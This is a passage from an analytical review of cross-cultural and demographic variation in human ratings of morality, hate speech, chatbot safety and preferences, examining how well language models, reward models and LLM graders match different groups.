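The correction's accuracy depends on α, which is estimated from a small sample. With five ratings per act, an α of .10 would raise the African-Islamic figure from .63 to .79, and an α of .30 would lower it to .57. Krippendorff's alpha also has several versions, and Santy and colleagues don't specify which they used. The formula requires one that treats the ratings as numbers, so that "bad" is closer to "very bad" than to "good".

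The formula also treats all disagreement within a region as noise, though some of it probably reflects real differences in judgment. The African-Islamic region includes South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Albania. If South Africans and Saudis judge an act differently, their ratings will disagree however carefully each person answers. The corrected correlation would then describe how well GPT-4 matches an average of very different countries, and could be a poor estimate of how well it matches any one of them.

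Another assumption is that raters answer independently. After every rating, though, the volunteers saw the AI's answer and the answers of others from their country. They couldn't change the rating they had just given, but they might have used the scale differently for the next one. This could have made people from the same country agree more with one another, or made everyone agree more with the AI.

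### Native and non-native speakers

Santy and colleagues also grouped the volunteers in the same study by whether English was their native language, and this comparison is much less noisy. Non-native speakers gave 2,157 ratings, about seven per act, with an α of .40. Native speakers gave 7,338, about 24 per act, with an α of .51. The correction is small for both groups, so its assumptions matter less.

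| | Native, published | Non-native, published | Native, corrected | Non-native, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | .76 | .62 | .77 | .68 |
| Delphi | .64 | .54 | .65 | .59 |
| GPT-4 | .71 | .64 | .72 | .70 |

Most of GPT-4's gap disappears, but most of Social Chemistry's remains, so noise doesn't explain the whole Western tilt. The American labels seem to fit native English speakers better, and Delphi, which learned mostly from those labels, shows a smaller gap of the same kind. GPT-4 learned from a much wider range of text, which may be why its answers fit the two groups almost equally well.

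This is only partly reassuring about GPT-4. The non-native speakers knew English well enough to take the test, and many of them may live in Western countries, so they probably resemble Americans more than most people who don't speak English do.

### Which acts the test left out

Selecting controversial acts was a sensible way to avoid filling the test with questions everyone answers alike. But an act that divides Americans may divide people elsewhere in much the same way, so the test may have contained few divergent items, meaning items on which the majorities of two populations disagree.

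The selection probably excluded some of the best test cases. Hardly any American objects to eating with the left hand, so a worker looking for American controversies would be unlikely to mark it. In India, the majority might be just as united in objecting to it. An act like this reveals far more about a model's cultural knowledge than one that divides opinion evenly in both countries.

A single correlation for each region can't fill this gap, even with perfect data. If GPT-4's answers correlated at exactly .75 with the true averages of each of two regions, those averages could still correlate with each other at anything from .13 to 1. GPT-4 could be right about different acts in each region, so the regions could disagree a great deal despite their equal scores.

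### What a fair comparison would take

In a fair comparison, every group would rate the same acts, with the same number of ratings per act. The comparison would also report a noise ceiling for each group, because average ratings are less reliable when a group's members agree less. To reach a reliability of .90, a group with an α of .51 needs about nine ratings per act, while one with an α of .20 needs 36. For 300 acts, the second group alone would have to provide 10,800 ratings, nearly as many as Santy and colleagues collected from everyone. Testing fewer acts would reduce that number, provided that enough of them were divergent items and the results for those items were reported separately.

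The survey of everyday norms in 90 societies meets more of these conditions, with about 280 participants per society. The models scored so far below its noise ceiling that noisy ratings can't explain how poorly they predicted the differences between societies.

A later study of Social Chemistry, *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025), solved part of the problem but was limited to the United States. The researchers took 400 of the dataset's rules, each rated by 50 people, and asked 11 models to estimate what share of people would agree with each one. This is closer to a test of prediction than asking for the models' own views. They then measured how far each model's choice on a five-option scale was from the most common choice in each demographic group.

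The models' choices were generally closest to those of younger people, and eight of the 11 models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year. Each rule had 50 ratings, but some groups may have given fewer of them than others, and the most common answer in a small group is less reliable. Galarnyk and colleagues didn't calculate a noise ceiling for each group.

A more serious problem is that the human ratings had an α of −.03, so people agreed no more than chance about which rules others would accept. When raters agree so little, a difference between groups may mostly reflect which options each group tends to pick. If young people usually choose "75–90%" and so does a model, the model will look aligned with the young even if it can't predict which rules they accept. That could also explain why all 11 models, from several companies, came out closest to people who had never married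 and had no children.

The wording of the prompt also mattered a lot. When the researchers described the options in a table, GPT-3.5's average distance from the human answers fell from about 1.8 options to 0.6.

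## Hate speech and chatbot safety labels

The study of volunteers from 87 countries had only a few ratings per act from some regions. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by collecting equal numbers of ratings from five countries: Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country labelled each of the 1,580 English social media posts in the dataset, CREHate, as hateful or not, and the majority determined the country's label.

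Of these posts, 980 came from an older dataset of mostly North American material. To find the other 600, the researchers asked people in the other four countries which groups face hate there and what words haters use for them, then searched Reddit and the YouTube channels of local news sites for those words.

### Two countries or two random groups

All five countries' labels matched on 56.2% of the posts. On another 25.5%, one country disagreed with the other four. These figures make the countries look more different than they are, because each country's label came from only five people. If 70% of a country's people would call a post hateful, the majority of a five-person panel would call it hateful 84% of the time, so two panels from the same country would give different labels 27% of the time.

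To separate differences between countries from differences between individuals, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 ratings of each post, drew two random groups of five, and took each group's majority label. They calculated how often the two labels matched across all posts, and repeated this 100,000 times. If nationality made no difference, two countries should agree about as often as two random groups.

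| Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% |
| Two random groups, on average | 81% |
| Two countries, on average | 78.8% |
| Britain and Singapore | about 77% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

The random groups' agreement had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the figures at either end of the table. Australians and Britons agreed more than random groups did, presumably because the random groups mixed people from all five countries.

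On average, though, nationality had little effect. Pairs of countries gave different labels to 21.2% of posts, and random groups to 19%, so about nine-tenths of the average disagreement between countries would have occurred even if nationality made no difference.

Part of the rest may come from how the researchers recruited people. They used Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. The two lowest figures in the table both involve Singapore, and comparing them with random groups can't establish whether Singaporeans differ from other people or Tictag users differ from Prolific users. The recruitment service can't fully explain who agrees with whom, because Americans and Britons used different services and still agreed more than random groups did.

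Some of the disagreement also reflects differences in what people know. A joke about Harlem counted as hateful everywhere except South Africa, and people can't be offended by it if they don't know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood. A comment containing a British slur for Travellers counted as hateful everywhere except Australia. When two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 posts that divided the countries, they most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by raters' personal bias on divisive topics. They inferred these causes without asking the raters for their reasons.

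Agreement between countries can vary widely by topic, which an overall average doesn't show. *Multi3Hate* (2024) compared how people from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled memes. On average, pairs of countries agreed on 78% of memes about religion but only 61% of those about LGBTQ+ people. The United States and China agreed on 42% of the LGBTQ+ memes. They would be expected to agree on at least half if both labelled memes at random but used "hateful" equally often.

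### GPT-4 and the American label

Lee and colleagues then asked five models whether each post was hateful, without naming a country. The table shows how often each model's answer matched each country's label.

| Model | US | Britain | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
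| Orca 2 | 69.1% | 70.0% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 67.5% | 68.6% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| OPT | 69.3% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 66.9% | 64.1% |

CREHate's results are mixed on whether models' predictions align with American norms. GPT-4 and OPT matched American labels best, but GPT-3.5 matched British ones best, and Flan-T5 matched American labels least, though its differences were too small to be statistically significant. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) nonetheless credits CREHate with revealing a systematic alignment with American norms.

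GPT-4's gap of 6 points between the United States and Singapore is more convincing. Singaporeans agreed with one another less than Americans did, so their labels are noisier. But when the researchers kept only posts on which all of a country's raters agreed, GPT-4 still matched more of the American labels (95.3%) than the Singaporean ones (87.1%). The two sets contained different posts, so one may have been easier than the other.

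A program that copied the labels from the panel of five Americans would have predicted Singapore's labels better than GPT-4 did. Britain and Singapore had the second-lowest agreement of any pair, at about 77%, so American and Singaporean labels must have matched on at least that share of posts.

Naming the country in the prompt didn't improve GPT-4's agreement with that country's labels. When the prompt asked whether a post was hateful in Singapore, agreement with Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. For the other four countries, agreement stayed the same or fell by less than a percentage point. Adding a country changed GPT-4's answers on 6.5% to 8% of posts, but the changes were wrong at least as often as they were right.

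All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) used CREHate again, but kept only the 365 posts labelled hateful in all five countries, so it can't show whether a model matches one country's labels better than another's.

### Seventy opinions on one reply

With five raters per country, you can't tell whether a country is nearly unanimous or evenly split. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings of each item. They asked raters to judge a chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. In an example that Hu and colleagues reproduce, a person says they are fine, and the chatbot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

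DICES has two parts. In the larger one, 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the smaller one, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations in a separate set, and the researchers later removed 19 of these raters for careless work.

Suppose 28 of 70 people call a reply unsafe. The majority label is "safe", the same label the reply would get if all 70 had called it safe. If you drew five of the 70 at random, their majority would call the reply unsafe about 32% of the time. From those five ratings alone, you couldn't tell that another five might easily have reached the opposite verdict. A company with the full count could instead block any reply that, for example, at least a fifth of people find unsafe.

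Even 70 ratings are not many for comparing two countries on a single conversation. If each country supplies 35 and about 40% of raters call the reply unsafe, the difference between the countries has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. You could detect a split of 60% against 20%, but not 45% against 35%.

A majority of ordinary people may also disagree with specialists. Aroyo and colleagues compared the American raters' majority labels for the 350 conversations with those of safety experts at Google. The labels differed on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". So a model that predicted the majority labels perfectly would look much too lenient if it were graded against the experts' labels.

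The counts are also sensitive to mistakes. Raters in the American part answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering dangers from hate to political endorsements, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". If someone ticked "yes" by mistake on 2.5% of questions, independently each time, they would call 33% of harmless conversations unsafe, which is also the share of "unsafe" ratings in the data. Most of those ratings were probably sincere, but even rare mistakes could explain much of the disagreement.

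### Which groups see safety differently

Aroyo and colleagues concentrated on the American part of DICES because its raters were better balanced. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used it in *GRASP* to test whether people agree more with members of their own demographic group than with everyone else. They divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders, both measured by Krippendorff's alpha (α), so a ratio above 1 means the group has a somewhat shared view. They then randomly reassigned the raters' demographic profiles many times to see how large a ratio would arise by chance.

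Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. Latino raters had a ratio of 1.14, and some combinations of race and gender had more extreme ratios, from 0.54 for Asian women to 1.26 for white men. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only the ratio for white men remained significant. The nine white men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", but nine people are too few to tell you much about white American men.

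The same paper analysed D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged whether 4,554 online comments were offensive. Region mattered more clearly here. The table shows five of the eight regions.

| Region | α within the region | α with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | .142 | .104 | 1.36 |
| North America | .143 | .110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | .135 | .111 | 1.22 |
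| Indian cultural sphere | .103 | .099 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) | .087 | .087 | 1.00 |

Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, and three still did after the correction for multiple tests. But all the values of α are very low. North American raters agreed with one another only a little more than chance would predict, and not much more than they agreed with raters from other regions. A region can also have a ratio near 1 without sharing everyone else's views. Raters from the Sinosphere agreed with outsiders significantly less than chance would predict, and they agreed with one another no more than they did with outsiders.

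Research on whether models agree more with some groups of raters than others has had mixed results. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) lists a study by Movva and colleagues in which GPT-4's judgments of DICES conversations did not clearly align with those of any race or gender.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on the American part of DICES. Their method draws a few human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than an acceptable margin. Four models passed when the human ratings were drawn from all raters, but three of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed when the ratings were drawn only from Latino raters.

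A model fails this test if the data can't show that it is good enough, so failing doesn't prove that it is worse than a human rater. Latino raters also agreed with one another more than other racial groups did, so replacing one of them with a model could reduce agreement more. Passing is a modest achievement when people agree so little, because the default margin lets disagreement rise by 10%. If the humans' α is .20, a model can lower it to .12 and still pass.

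In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) report a regional bias in four small open-weight models. They represented each model and each D3 rater by three numbers and checked which raters the models most resembled. When they calculated a model's numbers from other datasets, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

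The difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. About 36 of the 169 young African men were in the quarter of raters closest to a model, compared with the 42 expected if they were no different from raters overall. Sampling alone would often produce a difference of that size. The nearly identical results from all four models add little evidence because every comparison used the same 169 men, though the researchers see the agreement as a sign of bias in the text the models learned from.

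### Predicting one rater at a time

If people's backgrounds shape their judgments, knowing someone's background should help predict their ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 ratings by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each rater to learn that person's habits. They then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation, using one attribute at a time.

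Any extra layer might improve a model just by making it larger, so the researchers trained a control version with people shuffled between groups at random. The random groups in CREHate follow the same logic.

The models did no better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones. Their macro F1 scores (out of 100) for men were 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with shuffled groups, and for women 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences was statistically significant. The "ecological fallacy" of the title is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

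The result is less surprising because the model had already seen about 17 ratings from each person. Gender can be related to how strict people are and still add little to a prediction based on those ratings. Suppose women call 50% of comments toxic on average and men 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each gender. If you guess what percentage a stranger would call toxic, your typical error is 15.8 points, and knowing their gender reduces it to 15. If you have already seen 20 of their ratings, your error is about 9.1 points, and knowing their gender reduces it only to 8.9.

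In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on five datasets, including the American part of DICES, and gave it each rater's age, gender, race and education. For raters in the training data, these details improved the model's predictions, but an ID number alone improved them much more. For new raters, the details made almost no difference.

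The details had helped with familiar raters mainly when a rater's combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. The details brought no consistent benefit for people who shared their profile with many others.

### The same data, the opposite conclusion

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, used the same collection of toxicity ratings as the 2023 study and concluded that demographics contribute substantially. They offer two explanations for the earlier null result. One is that the 2023 study considered attributes one at a time, although a person's outlook may depend on a combination of them. The other is that its separate output layers had too few ratings per person to learn from.

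Both objections to the 2023 study are reasonable, but the 2025 study largely resolves them. It combined four attributes and had no separate layer for each rater, yet found no meaningful gain for new raters. However, it didn't include political views, which plausibly influence what people find toxic and which Zhang and Çöltekin included.

Zhang and Çöltekin's own experiment has a problem that the 2025 study had identified. They made sure that no comment appeared in both training and testing, but the same raters could. They also used at least six attributes at once. Six attributes with four options each allow 4,096 combinations, and the toxicity data had 4,408 raters, so many profiles may have identified individual raters. Shuffling the profiles or testing on new raters would have revealed this, but they did neither when they measured prediction.

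The size of the gain also depends on the encoder, the program that turns text into numbers for the model. The table shows F1 scores, where a perfect score is 1.

| Encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | .415 | .725 | .486 | .645 |
| BERT | .698 | .708 | .593 | .629 |
| RoBERTa | .702 | .710 | .613 | .645 |

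The main results use Sentence-BERT, where the gains from adding demographics look very large. With the other two encoders, the gains are only about .01 for hate speech and .03 to .04 for toxicity. Even these are hard to interpret, because the text-only model learned from majority labels while the model with demographics learned from individual ratings. Part of the improvement may come from that difference in training.

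Zhang and Çöltekin also found that raters with the same education level or political outlook were close together in the model's internal map. But the model calculates each rater's position from those attributes, so raters who share one would tend to be close together even if that attribute had nothing to do with their ratings.

### Do models side with the majority?

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, asked whether models agree more with some groups of raters than with others. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts for two tasks on toxicity, one on offensiveness and one on politeness. They then compared each label with every individual rating.

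Differences between groups were small and inconsistent. The models agreed slightly more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but slightly more with non-white raters in one of the toxicity tasks. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group over another were all between .46 and .55. On a given dataset, the three models usually agreed more with the same group, which suggests that the direction of the difference depended on the texts and their raters. These results are good evidence against a general bias towards white, male or college-educated raters in these models.

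The strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with a rater was how much the raters disagreed with one another. This is partly arithmetic. If ten people split 9 to 1 on whether a comment is toxic, a model can agree with nine of them, but if they split 5 to 5, it will agree with five whichever answer it gives. An even split could arise because two groups see the comment differently, so the finding doesn't rule out group differences.

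One of Brown and colleagues' toxicity datasets was the hate speech data from the study with volunteers from 87 countries, but they didn't compare countries. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) did include region in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. They analysed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets that raters from 45 countries had labelled as sexist or not, and concluded that demographics account for only 8% of the variation in the labels.

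The paper's own figures don't support that number. The estimated variance is 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between raters and 0.30 for language. This type of model also assumes a fixed variance of 3.29 for randomness in individual answers. Tweets therefore account for about 79% of the total, raters for 13% and language for 1%. The fixed variance accounts for about 8%, and it doesn't measure demographics.

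The model estimated the effects of demographics separately, and the odds that a rater in Africa would call a tweet sexist were only 0.06 times those of an otherwise similar rater in Europe. That comparison is somewhat artificial because it holds ethnicity constant, and the odds for Black raters were 5.5 times those for white raters. Multiplying the two gives about 0.3 for a Black rater in Africa compared with a white rater in Europe. If the white rater in Europe had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, the Black rater in Africa would have about a 24% chance.

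So the content of a tweet can matter most while region still makes a substantial difference. But telling the models about region didn't help much. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as a person of a particular gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, its accuracy fell from 76% to 75% in English and rose from 75% to 77% in Spanish.

### A small difference that reverses the majority

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears when you separate differences between countries from differences between groups within a country. Both of Orlikowski's studies used only raters in the United States. People in the same country may share many ideas about what is offensive even if they differ in age or education, so a null result for Americans doesn't contradict a difference between Britain and Singapore, as the researchers themselves point out.

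The studies also measure different things. CREHate compares countries' majority labels, while the null results concern predictions of individual ratings or agreement with them. A difference between countries can change the majority label while barely affecting these individual-level measures.

Suppose people in two countries rate 100 posts. On 90 of them, 70% of the people in each country give the same answer. On the other ten, 60% of Americans say "hateful" and 60% of Singaporeans say "not hateful". Someone who wants to predict individual ratings and always picks the most likely answer would do this well:

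| | 90 shared posts | 10 divergent posts | All 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without knowing the rater's country | 70% | 50% | 68% |
| Knowing the rater's country | 70% | 60% | 69% |
| Using the American majority's answer for Singaporeans | 70% | 40% | 67% |

Knowing the rater's country improves the predictions by one percentage point. In the 2023 study, scores for women varied by about that much from one training run to the next, so a gain that small would have been hard to detect. Even on the ten divergent posts, only 4% of the variation in ratings is between countries, and the rest is among people from the same country.

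A platform that follows the American majority when deciding whether to remove posts in Singapore would go against the Singaporean majority on ten posts out of 100. Yet it would agree with individual Singaporeans 67% of the time, only 2 points below the highest possible rate of 69%. In a study like the one by Brown and colleagues, a gap of that size would look like almost no bias.

The example also shows why panel size matters. With very large panels, the two countries' labels would differ on all ten divergent posts. With five raters per country, the labels would match by chance on 43% of those posts and differ on many of the 90 where the countries really agree. CREHate's labels are therefore much better for showing that countries differ on average than for identifying the posts on which they differ.

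D3 could help connect the two lines of research because it records both individual ratings and the raters' regions. Researchers could train a model on some raters' ratings and have it predict the other raters' ratings, once with their real regions and once with shuffled ones. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest using this kind of cross-cultural data in future work. To be informative, the test would also have to score predictions of each region's majority rating, with a separate score for the comments on which the majorities differ.

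## Preference ratings used to train and grade chatbots

A safety label records whether a reply is acceptable. To make a chatbot helpful, developers also need to know which acceptable replies people like best, but they can't ask a person about every reply the chatbot writes during training. They therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned the preferences of one group of raters, everyone who uses the chatbot gets answers written to suit that group.

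### How a reward model works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. For two answers, A and B,

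probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 3 makes it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' real choices as probable as possible.

The researchers then trained InstructGPT to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The penalty had a weight of only 0.02, which matters when people disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a secular reply to someone who is grieving and 40% prefer a religious one. An accurate reward model gives the secular reply an advantage of 0.41. If the chatbot was equally likely to write either one before training, the best it can do under this scoring rule is to write the secular reply with odds of

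e^(0.41 / 0.02)

to 1, or more than 600 million to 1. Real training stops far short of that limit, but it pushes in that direction, so a modest majority among the raters can become the answer that nearly every user sees.

### Raters left out of training

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had merely learned the habits of particular raters by dividing the raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters left out of training and 72.4% of the choices of raters included in it.

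That is close to the best anyone could do. Any two of the contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If raters split in the same proportion on every comparison, 84% of them must favour the more popular answer, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A predictor that always picks the more popular answer would then be right 84% of the time. If raters are unanimous on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest, the same predictor would be right only 73% of the time. The noise ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84%.

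But the people in the fifth group were new people from the same pool. Any taste that all 40 contractors shared would have helped the reward model predict the fifth group's preferences as much as those of the other four. In a second test, the researchers hired more raters through the same two companies without screening them, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The result therefore didn't depend on the screening, but this wasn't a test on a different population.

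The original pool of contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT wasn't mainly American. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% said they were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The other seven nationalities seem to have had one person each. So InstructGPT's ratings can't be explained simply as Americans rewarding American answers.

These raters were applying OpenAI's standards as well as their own tastes. OpenAI had chosen them partly because they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. They worked from detailed instructions, one of which said that "football" shouldn't mean American football, and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. If a Bangladeshi contractor does this job well, that is stronger evidence that OpenAI's standards can be taught than of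 what Bangladeshis want from a chatbot. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of its raters and researchers rather than to "human values" in general.

The survey includes perhaps four known Bangladeshis. If you trained a reward model without them and used it to predict their choices, as a test for national differences, the result would be mostly noise.

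### Raters born in 75 countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a much broader pool of 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries. The participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. The researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about topics that divide people in their community. Each participant wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what a good answer looks like, so participants judged by their own standards.

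The ranking of the models changed with the raters' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

Some of this movement must be chance. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 participants, the top places were spread fairly evenly among ten models. The regional rankings also rest on small groups, because at least 600 participants belonged to the British and American samples, which leaves at most 900 for the rest of the world. People in different regions also raised different topics, and the rankings changed with the topic. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more than people anywhere else. PRISM shows that a leaderboard depends on who rates the models and what they talk about, but it is weaker evidence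 that Africans in general prefer Mistral.

Disagreement within a single country is easier to see. In the American sample, even the model people chose most often would win only 45% of the time against three others picked at random, compared with 25% by chance, so no model would be the first choice of most Americans.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole American sample was slightly better than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who checked only the overall average would conclude that the all-white panel was better.

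PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, but they all spoke English and had signed up to do online studies for pay. The sample also leans towards white, Western and educated people.

### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed people who are harder to reach that way. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom," and had professionals translate them. Each participant saw 20 prompts and picked the best of four answers to each.

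One of the four answers was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3. For most prompts, the other three differed along one of two dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey, with one answer at each end and one balanced between them. The first dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. A traditional or survival choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular or self-expression one 1. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices.

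The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and scored those answers the same way. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular, self-expression side, while people's scores spread in every direction around the middle. To measure the overlap, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score any model got on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

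Part of that contrast comes from how they calculated the scores. Each American saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions. The main analysis dropped every prompt where the person chose Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, leaving about three choices per dimension. If people picked among the remaining answers at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's score averages about 20 answers, so the same randomness would give it a standard deviation of only 0.09. People would therefore look much more varied than models even if none of them had a settled preference.

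Dropping the default answer also removes the choices on which people sided with a model. When the researchers restored those choices, people's scores also leaned towards self-expression, although a substantial share in every country still fell on the survival side. So the 41% figure overstates how badly the models fit people's preferences, but there is much stronger evidence that the models' own answers are one-sided.

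People chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. You would expect this pattern if Llama writes mainly for American tastes. Careless answering can't easily explain the gap between the United States and India, because about 72% of Indian choices would have to be random to bring the American rate down to 35%. Translation might explain some of the gap, since Llama wrote its answers in English and half of the Indian participants read them in Hindi.

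Yet the two value dimensions did not explain differences between the five countries. When the default answer was excluded, the spread of preferences looked much the same in each country. On these dimensions, an Indian and an American who ask for gift ideas for a niece apparently differ no more than two Americans do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were about everyday tasks, while the World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride. Americans like Llama's default answers more than Indians do, and something other than these values must explain that, perhaps the style of writing.

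### Answers that raters never see

Recruiting a wider range of raters does little good if the answers they choose among are all alike. A person who wants a religious reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" can't express that preference by choosing among four secular ones, so the reward model won't learn it.

When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt independently, as is usual, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", those rates rose to 60% and 53%.

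To test how the variety of answers affects training, the researchers used PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o stand in for raters who consistently favoured one kind of value. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved a chatbot towards the favoured values. When the researchers instead used deliberately varied answers from a single model, the retrained chatbots beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. So PRISM's diverse raters were often choosing among answers that shared the same values.

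Zhang and colleagues used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree.

### Public views on OpenAI's rules

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a set of contentious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

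That figure is an average across all participants, about a third of whom lived in the United States. If Americans agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the average would be 80%. OpenAI also notes that the model doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect earlier raters' tastes rather than the document.

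*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), came closer to testing new populations. The researchers turned the first participants' stated reasons into criteria for each prompt, such as citing evidence from real trials of universal basic income, and scored new answers against them. Both the 685 returning participants and the 297 new people from 31 countries preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time.

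The similar result for newcomers is encouraging, and it comes from a harder test than leaving out eight of OpenAI's 40 contractors. But people almost anywhere might want an answer to cite evidence, so a single success rate is weak evidence about criteria on which countries probably differ, such as affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones.

### When the grader is a language model

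Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have one language model grade another's answers. Models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes about American norms, so a grading model may miss mistakes that it would make itself.

Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, removed this effect with a measure of similarity:

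similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both are right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so you'd expect them to agree on about 65%. If they really agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.42. (The full version also uses how much probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.)

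Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others on 8,707 difficult questions. The judges decided whether each written answer was right without seeing the answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of .84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to good judges, so the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The correlation fell to between .35 and .65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

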